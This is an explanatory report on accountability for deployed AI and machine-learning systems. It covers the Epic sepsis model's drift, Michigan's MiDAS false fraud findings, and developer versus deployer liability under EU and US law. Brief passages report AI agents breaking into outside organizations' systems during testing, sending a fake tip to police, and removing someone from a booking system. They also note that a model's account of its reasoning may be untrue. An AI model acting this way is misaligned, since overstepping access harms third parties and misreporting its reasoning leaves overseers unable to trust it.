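Software can raise an alert without human help, but in their review Naveed and colleagues found only two common automatic responses, blocking an unsafe output and retraining the model. Any other response to a genuine alert has to wait for a person, and organizations must decide "who has authority to act". Naveed and colleagues recommend settling, for every monitor, who investigates its alerts and who can approve a response. This is sensible advice, though they don't report a test of it. Nirujan and colleagues add that organizations may have neither clear ownership nor much incentive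 to create it, and that few of the studies they reviewed give a concrete way to assign responsibility.

All of this evidence is weaker for generative AI. The review by Naveed and colleagues included 50 sources on generative AI, of which 46 came from outside academic publishing and 33 were the websites of monitoring tools. Much of the literature on monitoring these systems therefore comes from companies that sell monitoring products.

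### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients are more likely to survive if they get antibiotics early. Epic, whose software also drafts replies to patients' messages, supplied hospitals with a model that scored each patient's risk of sepsis and could alert staff when the score was high. The model was a fairly simple statistical formula. Epic developed it using data from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, and hundreds of hospitals later used it.

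Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis will have a higher score than one who doesn't. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect model would get 1.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports an independent test of the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019, which found an AUC of 0.63. With an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model would have raised alerts for 18% of patients and still missed 67% of those who developed sepsis. Only about one in eight of the patients it flagged had sepsis, and doctors had already spotted many of these cases. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model flagged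 183 (7%) who had not received antibiotics in time.

The two AUC figures come from different tests. Epic's definition of sepsis relied on billing codes and doctors' orders, while the Michigan researchers used clinical criteria. A model can look good under the first definition by picking up on doctors' suspicions. If a doctor orders antibiotics because a patient looks septic, and the order raises the patient's score, the model is "predicting" something the doctor already suspects. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran and colleagues, 2024), a later study at Michigan, supports this explanation. When the researchers counted only the scores from before doctors had ordered a blood culture, a standard test for infection, the model did about as well as chance.

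The pandemic then changed the mix of patients. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the weeks before and after the first COVID-19 cases arrived. Daily alerts rose by 43% even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The study didn't check how many alerts were right, and some COVID-19 patients really were septic. But *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a letter by Finlayson and colleagues (2021), reports that the University of Michigan's hospital turned the model off in April 2020 because of spurious alerts. This was a clear case of drift, since fever had become a much poorer sign of bacterial sepsis.

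Epic responded to the 2021 validation by saying that the researchers had left out the tuning a hospital needs to do before using the model, which would make the hospital responsible for checking it on local patients. This view has some merit, since only the hospital had the patients' records, and results did vary between hospitals. In a randomized trial at MetroHealth in Cleveland, Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) found that emergency patients got antibiotics sooner when the same model alerted doctors and pharmacists. But a hospital that buys a finished product from its main software supplier can easily assume that the supplier has tested it. Many also seem to skip the check. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong and colleagues, 2025) found that 65% of US hospitals used predictive models in 2023, and that 61% of those had tested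 their models' accuracy on their own patients. In October 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the sepsis model and now recommended training it on each hospital's own data before use.

The Michigan hospital had most of the five things an owner needs. It had the authority to switch the model off, and it had statisticians and a committee in charge of clinical AI. At first it lacked information, because nobody outside Epic had published a thorough test of the model, and the hospital's own researchers had to produce one. A small hospital without statisticians would have lacked the resources too. Epic had the resources and could change the formula, but it had no clear duty to answer for the model's accuracy at any particular hospital. There is no published evidence that the lack of a successor played a part.

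### Michigan's unemployment fraud system

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) is only loosely a machine learning case, because most of its errors came from following rules that people had written. It is included here because it involved a similar chain of organizations, and courts spent years working out who should be held responsible for it.

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency started using MiDAS in October 2013, after spending about $47 million on it. FAST Enterprises built the main system, SAS Institute supplied fraud-detection software, and CSG Government Solutions helped manage the project. MiDAS compared what claimants had told the agency with what their employers had reported. When the two differed, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, often to an online account that the person no longer used. If no answer came within 10 days, the system could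 decide that the claimant had committed fraud, with no human involved. The agency then demanded the benefits back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

One faulty rule took earnings that an employer had reported for a whole three-month quarter and spread them evenly across the weeks. Someone who had worked in January and claimed benefits in March would then seem to have been paid while claiming to be unemployed. A person looking at the file could have seen the mistake in minutes.

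An early review by the agency covered 22,427 of the cases that the computer had decided alone and found no fraud in 93% of them. By August 2017 the agency had reviewed 62,784 fraud findings from the system's first two years. It judged that 85% of those made by the computer alone were wrong, as were 44% of those in which staff had played some part. These percentages are shares of fraud accusations, not of all claims, and some of the people cleared of fraud may still have received money by honest mistake. The 44% error rate shows that involving staff was far from enough to make the findings reliable.

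Several claimants sued the contractors and some agency officials in federal court in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute*. In January 2019 the US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit let the claimants pursue their claim that officials had denied them due process, meaning fair notice and a chance to respond. The judges had to assume at that stage that the claimants' account was true, so the ruling did not find anyone liable. The appeal concerned the officials and did not address the contractors' liability. To win against a contractor under the US Constitution, the claimants had to show that a private company had in effect acted as part of the state. The trial court let the case against FAST continue past the opening stage, but that decision did not hold FAST responsible for the false accusations.

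The compensation that claimants received came from the state. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, a separate case against the agency alone, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that people could seek damages from the state for violating their right to due process. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement that October, nine years after MiDAS went live.

MiDAS had an owner. The agency ran it, had the legal power to stop it, and in 2015 did stop it from deciding fraud cases alone. Claimants also found individual officials to sue. The most obvious gap was that the agency did not have to answer to anyone who could object in time. Many of the accused never saw the questionnaire, and their right to claim damages was established only when a state supreme court ruled on it. According to press reports, the agency's penalty fund grew from about $3 million to more than $69 million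 in little over a year, so its errors were bringing in money. The agency also lacked information that it could have obtained by reading a sample of its own files, and it chose to do without skilled staff to review the accusations. The public record contains too little about who took over the system, and when, to judge whether a successor was missing.

### Lapses that an owner could not have prevented alone

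A named owner at the agency might have read that sample of files, or might just have been pleased that the penalty fund was growing. The sepsis model is a better example of a missing owner, because Epic and the hospitals could each assume that the other had checked it. But some of the problems in this case and the others had other causes.

Sometimes the data needed to check a model don't exist. If a sepsis alert is correct and a nurse gives antibiotics so quickly that the patient never becomes seriously ill, the records can make the alert look like a false alarm. The model's owner can ask for better records, but they can't show what would have happened without the alert. Leest and colleagues heard of the same problem from companies whose systems acted on their own predictions. One team dealt with it by leaving part of its traffic alone to see what happened. Others said that regulation or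 the consequences of mistakes ruled this out, and withholding treatment from patients with suspected sepsis would be unethical. In other cases, the outcome becomes known only months later.

Money is another limit. In the survey by Naveed and colleagues, two thirds of respondents worked in teams of ten people or fewer. Asked about the difficulties of monitoring, respondents most often mentioned the extra work and cost, including false alarms and the storage of large amounts of data. Only about a third of respondents answered that question, so the ranking of difficulties is uncertain. Some teams in the group discussions had put off measuring real-world results because building the next model came first. The delay was partly due to a shortage of money and partly a choice, and a strong owner might have chosen differently.

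There are also gaps in monitoring methods. Kalinowski and colleagues' respondents most often complained of having to build their own monitoring tools and of not knowing what to measure, and naming an owner solves neither problem. Buying a tool may not help much. Of the 78 sources in Naveed and colleagues' review that presented a monitoring tool or technique, 45 gave no formal evaluation of it and only nine had evaluated it on a live system. An owner could follow a tool's instructions exactly and still not know whether it would catch a serious fault.

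These causes overlap, so it is hard to count the lapses due to each. A team without an owner may be short of money because nobody argued for a budget, and short of data because nobody asked for the logs. Survey respondents also have their own reasons for favoring one explanation, since engineers may prefer to blame unclear management and managers a lack of tools.

The two failures also can't show how much having an owner reduces the risk, because they are far from a random sample. The public knows about MiDAS because people lost their wages and went to court, and about the sepsis model because a university hospital had researchers who could test it and publish the result. The record leaves out systems whose failures were never publicized and systems that worked well even though nobody maintained them. There may be many of the second kind, since a simple model in a stable setting can run for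 years without trouble. Researchers would have to compare similar systems with and without an owner to measure the difference.

A model that has an owner can still be hard to maintain. In *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*, Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2024) interviewed 18 engineers who had each been responsible for a model in use. The engineers described on-call rotas for dealing with failures, which many of the teams in the surveys seem to have lacked. They still complained of alert fatigue, and of filters and checks that had piled up over the years until the whole system was hard to manage.

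## The case for keeping the developer responsible

The company that trained a frontier model can retrain it when it goes wrong, but a hospital that rents access to the model can't, and neither can the integrator that sold the hospital the assistant. Many people conclude that the developer should stay responsible for the model wherever it is used. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green who accuses the European Commission of scrapping rules to please Donald Trump, also wants developers to be liable. "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative," she told the European Parliament in October. People call it junk, she said, and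 hold the manufacturer liable (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

A flaw in a frontier model spreads to the products built on it. If the model tends to leave out side effects, it may do so in every hospital assistant that uses it, and one fix to the model could help all of them.

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi gave this kind of argument its standard form in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He held that the law should place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, whom lawyers now call the cheapest cost avoider. That party then has a reason to take the precaution, which keeps the combined cost of accidents and their prevention as low as possible. *AI Agents & Liability*, a position paper on how fault-based law applies to AI agents, similarly treats "Who is best able to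 prevent harms?" as one of its two main questions.

Suppose that 500 hospitals use assistants built on one model, and that the model's drafts often omit side effects, which causes $20,000 of harm a year at each hospital, or $10 million in all. The developer could fix the problem by spending $2 million a year on extra training and testing. Or each hospital could pay a pharmacist $10,000 a year to check the drafts, which would cost $5 million in all. If the law makes hospitals pay for the harm, each will hire the pharmacist, because that costs less than the $20,000 of harm. Patients will be safe, but society will have spent $3 million a year more than it needed to. If the law makes the developer pay for the harm, the developer will spend the $2 million to avoid paying $10 million.

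Which option costs less depends on the number of customers. With 100 hospitals, the pharmacists would cost $1 million in total, half the price of the retraining. At 200 hospitals, the costs would be equal. Frontier models have many customers, so when the flaw is in the model itself, it will often be cheaper for the developer to fix it than for every customer to work around it.

A rule that makes the developer liable spares the hospitals from having to bargain for the same result. In principle, they could each put in $4,000 to pay the developer to retrain the model, but they would have to find one another, agree on shares, and negotiate with a company that most of them have no contract with.

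People still disagree about when the developer should pay. Under negligence, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays for the harm its product causes, however careful it was. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes the choice between them as a core dispute about AI agents, which are systems that act on a user's behalf.

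Suppose the retraining would cost $12 million and prevent $10 million of harm to patients. A court applying negligence would probably not blame the developer for refusing to retrain, so the patients would bear the loss. Under strict liability, the developer still wouldn't retrain, but it would owe the patients $10 million. It could recover the money by charging each hospital $20,000 a year more, and a hospital that didn't think the assistant was worth the higher price would stop using it.

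### Europe's new rules for software

The EU has long had strict liability for defective products, but the old law left it unclear whether software was a product. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, defines software as a product. It applies to products that companies first place on the EU market or put into service from December 9, 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless.

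The European Union's directive covers software whether it runs on the customer's machine or in the cloud. Its recitals, explanatory notes that help courts interpret it, also class the providers of AI systems as manufacturers. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect, and a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. A line under each draft telling the doctor to check it would probably not protect the maker. The recitals do exclude information from the definition of a product, so a company might argue that a misleading draft is only information. A patient would answer that the defect lies in the software that wrote it, and courts will have to decide.

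The rules on defects that appear after launch matter most for monitoring. Normally a manufacturer can escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it put the product on the market. That defense fails if the defect comes from software, an update, or the lack of an update needed for safety, as long as the product is still under the manufacturer's control. Control includes being able to supply updates. A developer that serves its model online can change the model at any time, so the defense will rarely help.

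The rule doesn't require manufacturers to monitor their products or, according to the recitals, to provide updates, but a manufacturer that could have provided an update may have to pay for the consequences of not doing so. It is unclear how far the rule covers drift. If a new drug comes into use and the drafts give outdated advice, a patient could argue that the assistant lacked an update "necessary to maintain safety". The manufacturer would surely point out that the recitals discuss missing updates mainly in connection with security flaws. It could also try to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the most advanced knowledge available while it controlled the product, though member states can remove this defense for some products.

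In the hospital example, the integrator would be the manufacturer of the assistant, and the developer would most likely be the manufacturer of a component. An injured patient could sue the integrator without working out whether the fault lay in the prompt or the model. If a defect in the model made the assistant defective, the patient could recover the whole loss from either company, and the one that paid could try to recover some of it from the other under national law. The doctor's failure to notice the missing side effect would not reduce what the companies owed the patient. Neither company could use its license terms to avoid paying the patient, which removes much of the barrier that Nissenbaum called ownership without liability.

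As a component maker, however, the developer isn't liable if the defect is attributable to the design of the finished product or to instructions from that product's manufacturer. If the integrator's prompt limits drafts to 60 words and the side effects get cut as a result, the developer could reasonably blame the prompt. The directive therefore only partly supports keeping the developer responsible, since the integrator will often be the easiest company to sue.

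Claimants get some help with evidence. A court can order a company to disclose what it knows, and will presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. It makes the same presumption if the product lacks logging that the law requires. Where an AI system's complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect if the patient shows that one is likely, and the company can then try to prove otherwise.

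These rules cover death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), and damage to property or personal data. They don't cover purely financial loss, discrimination or breaches of privacy on their own. A European case like Michigan's false fraud accusations would mostly fall outside them, even though people in Michigan lost their wages. The directive takes effect through national laws, some of which are late. Five days before the deadline, the Austrian government had not yet sent a bill to parliament (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

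### The directive Europe dropped

A companion law, the AI Liability Directive, might have covered more of those losses. The Commission proposed it in 2022 to make it easier to sue under national fault-based law. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault caused what its system did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law and help European companies compete.

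Calls to revive it grew louder in October 2026, after reports that AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had got into outside organizations' systems during testing. In a European Parliament debate on October 22, the Maltese Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the center-right, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full set of rules. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, has also said the Act is sufficient to deal with the risks of autonomous agents, according to a conversation in Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* Members aren't split entirely along party lines, as Axel Voss, a German from the center-right, is among those who see gaps in the law.

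Virkkunen and Kokalari are answering a somewhat different question from their critics. The AI Act lets the Commission demand information from developers and fine them, which may well prevent some harm, but a fine doesn't compensate the person who was hurt.

### Washington's turn to lawsuits

In the United States, some of the people calling for liability want fewer rules. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, think existing liability law would work better than new regulation. On October 9, 2026, the administration's new Super Intelligence Force warned developers to immediately disclose incidents involving their models and "remedy any and all harm". The warning followed Anthropic's disclosure that its models had sent a fake tip to the police during testing.

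Existing law seems poorly suited to holding anyone responsible for what an AI agent does. The main US hacking law requires proof of intent, which is difficult to establish when an agent breaks into a computer without being told to. Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, warned that an agent might do something for which a person could be prosecuted, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

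Members of Congress have proposed several ways to close the gap. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. It would also cover the operators of AI agents, with criminal as well as civil penalties (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act is closer to strict liability because developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. It is meant to help third parties sue (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

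The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. In early December 2026 it was still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Axios describes an Australian case of the sort the act addresses. A man wanted a place in a full fitness class, and his AI agent allegedly broke into the booking system and removed someone else from the list. The person who lost the place had no contract with anyone involved. The act applies less clearly to a patient who receives a misleading draft, because a doctor read and sent it, and a court would have to decide whether the omission counted as the model's "action".

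Incidents during testing are also the easiest cases for holding a developer responsible. When Anthropic's models sent the fake tip, Anthropic had both trained the models and set them to work, so there was no integrator or hospital to share the blame. Most harm from a product like the drafting assistant will involve several companies, and the law is much less settled in those cases.

### What vendors owe hospitals

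In health care, the argument for keeping the developer responsible centers on contracts. DHInsights' *Health systems stood up AI governance for launch* (2026) describes a meeting of health technology leaders in Los Angeles. Nearly every health system now has a committee to examine a new AI tool before launch, but few can explain as clearly who checks the tool for drift 18 months later. The committee may never see AI features that a vendor switches on in software the hospital already owns. The leaders expected this to change what hospitals mean by a partnership with a vendor.

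In October 2026, Nirav Shah of Endeavor Health and Danny Lee of Johns Hopkins Medicine Community Physicians discussed vendors' accountability after launch with Becker's Hospital Review. Both are chief medical information officers, the doctors who oversee a health system's clinical software. Dyrda (2026), in *'AI is a living organism'*, frames this accountability as what vendors "owe" health systems once a tool is live. The comparison suggests why a one-time sale is a poor fit, since a hospital using a product that keeps changing needs the supplier to keep maintaining it and, at a minimum, to give notice before the model changes.

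In a hospital, "vendor" usually means the company that sold the finished product, such as Epic, so these expectations fall first on the integrator in this example. The integrator can promise to test new versions and answer complaints, but it can promise to retrain the model only if the developer has made it the same promise. A small software company has little power to get that promise. Legal liability would give the developer a reason to act even without it.

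### Purposes the developer never hears about

A developer can be the cheapest avoider of a harm only if it knows the harm could occur. Omitting a drug's side effects matters little when a model summarizes a novel, but it is a serious fault when the model writes to patients. Beyond its accountability horizon, the developer may not know which of these its customers are using the model for, and it can observe only so much even when it hosts the model.

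One reply is that developers can set conditions of sale. They can ask customers to declare any medical use, require them to test the system and report incidents, and cut off those who refuse. They can also charge more for risky uses, as insurers do. This is a good reply for a developer's direct customers. But the hospital is three steps away, so the developer would have to make the cloud platform and the integrator pass its conditions on, and then find out whether anyone was following them. It would also have little to base its prices on, because few claims have reached a judgment.

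A developer can use conditions of sale to avoid responsibility as well as to exercise it. A ban on medical use is easy to write, and the developer can keep selling to customers it suspects of ignoring the ban. Under the EU directive, such a ban couldn't exclude the developer's liability to an injured patient. In a country without such a rule, the patient might be able to sue only the hospital.

Some faults also start outside the developer's organization. Suppose a hospital changes its record templates and the assistant can no longer read patients' allergies. The hospital's own staff could fix this in an afternoon. The developer would have to inspect hundreds of hospitals' records to find the fault, if the hospitals allowed it. By Calabresi's own test, the hospital or the integrator should be responsible for that fault. Only the developer can retrain a closed model, but retraining is only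 one possible repair, and an update that fixes a fault in one product may cause problems in another.

### Paying after the harm

Liability pays people after they have been hurt, and a lapse in monitoring can last a long time before that. In Michigan, nine years passed between the launch of the fraud-detection system and the settlement. Supporters answer that the threat of liability helps prevent harm in the first place. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, by a skeptic, describes their hope for a "race to the top" in safety and concedes that they have a point.

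The threat works only if the developer expects to pay. In the example with 500 hospitals, the developer spends $2 million on the repair because it would otherwise face a $10 million bill. If victims recover only a tenth of their losses, the expected bill falls to $1 million, and the developer saves money by leaving the flaw alone. The repair is worthwhile only if victims recover more than a fifth. A low share is quite plausible, because many patients would never learn that a draft should have contained a warning. The EU's rules on disclosing evidence should raise the share somewhat, but they help only people who already suspect something went wrong.

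A regulator could step in before anyone is hurt. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that senators discussed a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. But the government would then be supervising developers directly, a much bigger role than it would have under Bessent's proposal to rely on liability.

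Eastland found few precedents on who pays for damage by a rogue agent or how careful a developer has to be. One of the best-known chatbot rulings was against Air Canada, which deployed the chatbot. In June 2026, a German court held Google liable for false statements in its AI search summaries (Schneier, 2026, *AI and Liability*). But Google both made and published those summaries, so the case gives little guidance on a developer whose model reaches the public through three other companies.

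Lawmakers could settle some of this in advance. The European think tank interface points to Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, which moves liability from the person in the car to the manufacturer or software developer once the car drives itself to a certain degree. The assistant hasn't reached the equivalent point, because doctors still read its drafts. Srinivasan (2026), a law student at Berkeley, sets out some options for assigning liability when a product combines agents from several developers. Each developer could be liable for the full loss or for a share that matches its fault, or courts could presume that the developer of the agent directing the others is mainly responsible. Maarten Herbosch of KU Leuven, whose work appears in The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, argues that targeted changes to existing law would be enough.

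Even a clear rule could lead hospitals to drop a useful check. If the developer paid for all the harm, each hospital could save $10,000 a year by letting the pharmacist go. Under Calabresi's argument, that saving is the expected benefit when the harm comes from a flaw in the model. But the pharmacist might also have noticed when the drafts stopped mentioning allergies because the hospital had deleted that field from its own template. The developer could not fix that by retraining the model.

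## The case for making the deploying organization responsible

If the hospital itself had to pay for the harm, it would have good reason to keep that pharmacist. The hospital chose to use AI to draft replies, and it decides which messages the assistant handles. Its staff know the patients and see what happens to them afterward. It gains from the time its doctors save, and it can turn the drafts off the same day without anyone's permission. It already answers for mistakes by its nurses and by many of the contractors it hires, so supporters of this view see no reason to treat its software differently.

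The argument is strongest where deployers' uses carry different risks. Suppose an assistant saves two hospitals $25,000 each a year in doctors' time. One uses it for questions about appointments, where its mistakes cause $2,000 of harm a year. The other uses it for questions about cancer drugs, where they cause $38,000. A developer that had to pay for all this harm, and couldn't tell which hospital's use was riskier, would add $20,000 a year to the price for each. Both would keep using the assistant, although the second hospital's use does more harm than good. If each hospital paid for its own harm, the second would limit the assistant to safer questions or hire someone to check its answers. This assumes that a hospital knows roughly how much harm those answers cause, which it can learn only by monitoring them.

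### Treating software like staff

In a June 2026 essay, the security expert Bruce Schneier compares AI agents to employees. He writes that AI agents "are agents of the person or organization that deploys them" and that the law should treat them that way. A company that hires people to write summaries is liable for their errors, and a contract that a human agent signs in a company's name binds the company. If software were exempt, companies would have a reason to replace their writers, lawyers and doctors with it just to escape liability.

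Schneier also mentions a plan by Visa and OpenAI to build personal agents that make purchases, and asks whether Visa will take responsibility when an agent buys something the customer doesn't want. Because the two companies are building the service together, "whoever deploys it" may not mean just one of them.

The comparison with staff has limits. A manager can ask a nurse why she gave certain advice and usually get a useful answer. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, by Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), points out that a language model's account of its own reasoning may be plausible but untrue. An agent built elsewhere may also take risks that the company using it would not accept, and the company may have trouble noticing or changing this. Employees also mostly make mistakes independently, whereas one model update could introduce the same mistake at hundreds of hospitals overnight.

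The patient should still have someone to turn to. A hospital that takes on a nurse through an agency can answer to the patient for the nurse's mistakes while holding the agency to its promise to check the nurse's qualifications. The comparison supports making the deployer answer to the people it serves, but it doesn't show that the deployer should bear the whole cost.

In September 2026, Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), also rejected the idea that an AI agent can take the blame. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, says he refuses to treat agents as independent actors. Commentators disagree about which company this leaves responsible. Hennis (2026), in *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction*, published on the website of a firm that sells AI training, says it is whoever gave the agent its instructions, which would usually be the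 deployer. Townhall's *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (2026) refers to those who "build and deploy" AI, which also includes developers.

Ferguson's earlier record suggests some sympathy for developers. In 2024, as a commissioner, he dissented when the FTC penalized Rytr, the maker of an AI writing tool that could produce fake customer reviews. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, Ferguson argued that punishing a developer because others might misuse a general tool stretched the agency's authority and could discourage innovation. But the Rytr case concerned customers who might use a working tool to deceive, so it offers little guidance on a hospital that uses a tool honestly and gets bad drafts.

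### What courts have decided about chatbots

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerned advice from the chatbot on Air Canada's website. After a grandmother's death in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. It answered that passengers who had already traveled could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's date, but linked to a page that contradicted it. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights and applied in time. The airline refused the refund, although an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

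Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member said this amounted to calling the chatbot "a separate legal entity", a phrase that people often wrongly attribute to the airline. He found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to keep the chatbot accurate. He saw no reason for customers to check one part of the site against another. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

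This well-known decision provides limited information about AI. Air Canada didn't explain what kind of chatbot it used, so readers can't tell whether the chatbot used a language model or who had built it. The airline also failed to produce the contract terms it wanted to rely on.

A German case from May 2026 is closer to the hospital's situation, because the deployer blamed an outside firm. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm decided the case, and Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer organization, has published the judgment. Aesthetify, a company that offers beauty treatments, had a chatbot on its website. In April 2025 someone asked the chatbot whether the two doctors who run the company were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. It falsely said they were and offered to book an appointment. The claim did not appear elsewhere on the website.

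Aesthetify told the court that the chatbot worked autonomously, and that a contractor had built, configured and trained it using only the company's own accurate material. The court still ordered the company to stop making the false claims. Under German competition law, a business is responsible for the contractors it uses. The judges also thought that Aesthetify had enough influence over the chatbot, since after the complaint it quickly arranged a new instruction and a filter that blocked the German word for "specialist". They said it could have done so before launch, because patients were obviously going to ask about the doctors' qualifications. They rejected the argument that customers know not to trust chatbots, and doubted that Aesthetify would have installed one if it believed that.

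*A chatbot gone astray*, an account of the case by the law firm HÄRTING, describes the test as whether a company is responsible for the tool and has enough influence over it. The hospital would probably meet this test for a fault it could fix by rewriting a prompt. If the fault were in the model itself, the hospital might only be able to turn the assistant off. The court didn't have to consider that situation. It also didn't decide whether the contractor was liable too, because nobody had sued the contractor. The court gave Aesthetify leave to appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

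The best-known German ruling is less useful for this argument. LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, issued an interim injunction against Google on May 28. A search for a publisher's name and the German word for "scam" had produced an AI summary that began by confirming that the publisher was known for dubious business practices. The system had apparently confused the publisher with unrelated companies. The publisher's lawyers complained on February 2. Google sent them to an online form and asked for more information three weeks later.

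The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports that the Munich court treated the summary as Google's own statement because the system had evaluated the results and presented them in its own words and order. Google has said that its summaries "reflect" information already on the web, but the court found that none of the linked pages connected the publisher with the other companies. German courts have usually not required search engines to check every page they list, because people could hardly use the internet without search engines. The Munich court saw no such need for the summaries. It also ruled that readers' ability to check the links did not excuse Google, because the summary read like a complete answer.

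The court held Google responsible because Google had introduced the AI and offered it to users, as a deployer does, and because Google alone could influence the algorithms, as normally only a developer can. In the hospital's supply chain, the deployer and the developer are different companies. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, nonetheless concludes that every business that lets generative AI speak to the public on its behalf is now responsible for the output. That may turn out to be right, but an interim ruling by a regional court is limited support for such a broad conclusion. Google announced in June that it would appeal, according to Xpert.Digital's *When AI commits character assassination* (2026).

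American courts had apparently decided no similar case by June 2026, according to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026). In California, a 2025 law, AB 316, prevents a defendant that "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from escaping a civil claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was partly at fault, so a hospital sued over its AI software could still blame the developer.

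### The regulated-user model

Reed and colleagues offer a more developed version of this view. They study how British and EU rules on online platforms, personal data, financial services and AI apply to systems that act without human approval. Their "user" is a regulated organization that uses AI, such as a bank, and corresponds to the deployer here. They argue that, from a regulator's point of view, this organization has to remain the main responsible party because it runs the service in which the AI acts, even though it can't control everything the AI does. They also argue that companies further up the chain should share accountability, depending on how much they contributed to a risk, what they knew about it and how well they could have prevented it.

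Suppose a bank uses an agent to handle customers' complaints, and the agent starts rejecting valid ones. The regulator would go to the bank first. The bank would have to show that it had looked for such risks before launch, put safeguards in place, monitored the agent and corrected it. If the fault came from a model change the developer hadn't disclosed, the developer would have to account for that as well. The bank couldn't defend itself by pointing out that no employee had made the decisions.

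The Dutch tax authority's automated scoring system marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected of fraud. The tax authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate and that the problem was a poorly understood model. The Dutch data protection authority rejected this argument and held that an organization that deploys such a system and uses its output is responsible for it.

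Regulators often enforce their rules more leniently than the wording suggests. Reed and colleagues explain that even a good system of checks can only reduce risk, so regulators have difficulty justifying a heavy penalty for an isolated failure. They describe the resulting standard as something like due diligence, which is stricter than reasonable care but less than a guarantee. For AI decisions that are hard to measure, they suggest asking whether the system did at least as well as a person would have. A hospital could apply that test quite easily by having doctors compare the assistant's drafts with replies that colleagues wrote unaided.

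Reed and colleagues propose a model that no regulator has yet tried in full on autonomous AI, which is a better reason for caution than Microsoft's funding of the research. Microsoft sells access to AI models, so it might prefer that responsibility stay with its customers, but Reed and colleagues also want regulators to reach suppliers like Microsoft.

### Risks that deployers cannot control

Reed and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in holding the deployer responsible. A supplier may keep what it knows about a risk confidential, or may not realize that it has created one. Some risks arise only when one company's model is combined with another company's software. When a regulator puts the whole burden on the deployer, the deployer becomes liable for dangers it couldn't have understood or prevented.

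The disclaimers in providers' standard contracts can make this worse. Suppose the hospital pays an integrator $50,000 a year under a contract that limits the integrator's liability to one year's fees. A patient wins $2 million from the hospital because a new model version dropped a warning. The hospital can recover at most $50,000 from the integrator and has no contract with the developer, so it may have to pay the other $1.95 million itself. Although the integrator agreed to switch models, it loses no more than the $50,000 it could have owed for a much smaller mistake.

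A hospital could try to negotiate better terms, but Reed and colleagues expect suppliers of AI agents to resist making promises about the agents, since the main risk is that an agent will do something nobody predicted. That is reasonable given how outsourcing usually works, but they did not survey actual AI contracts, so it isn't known how many customers get better terms when they ask.

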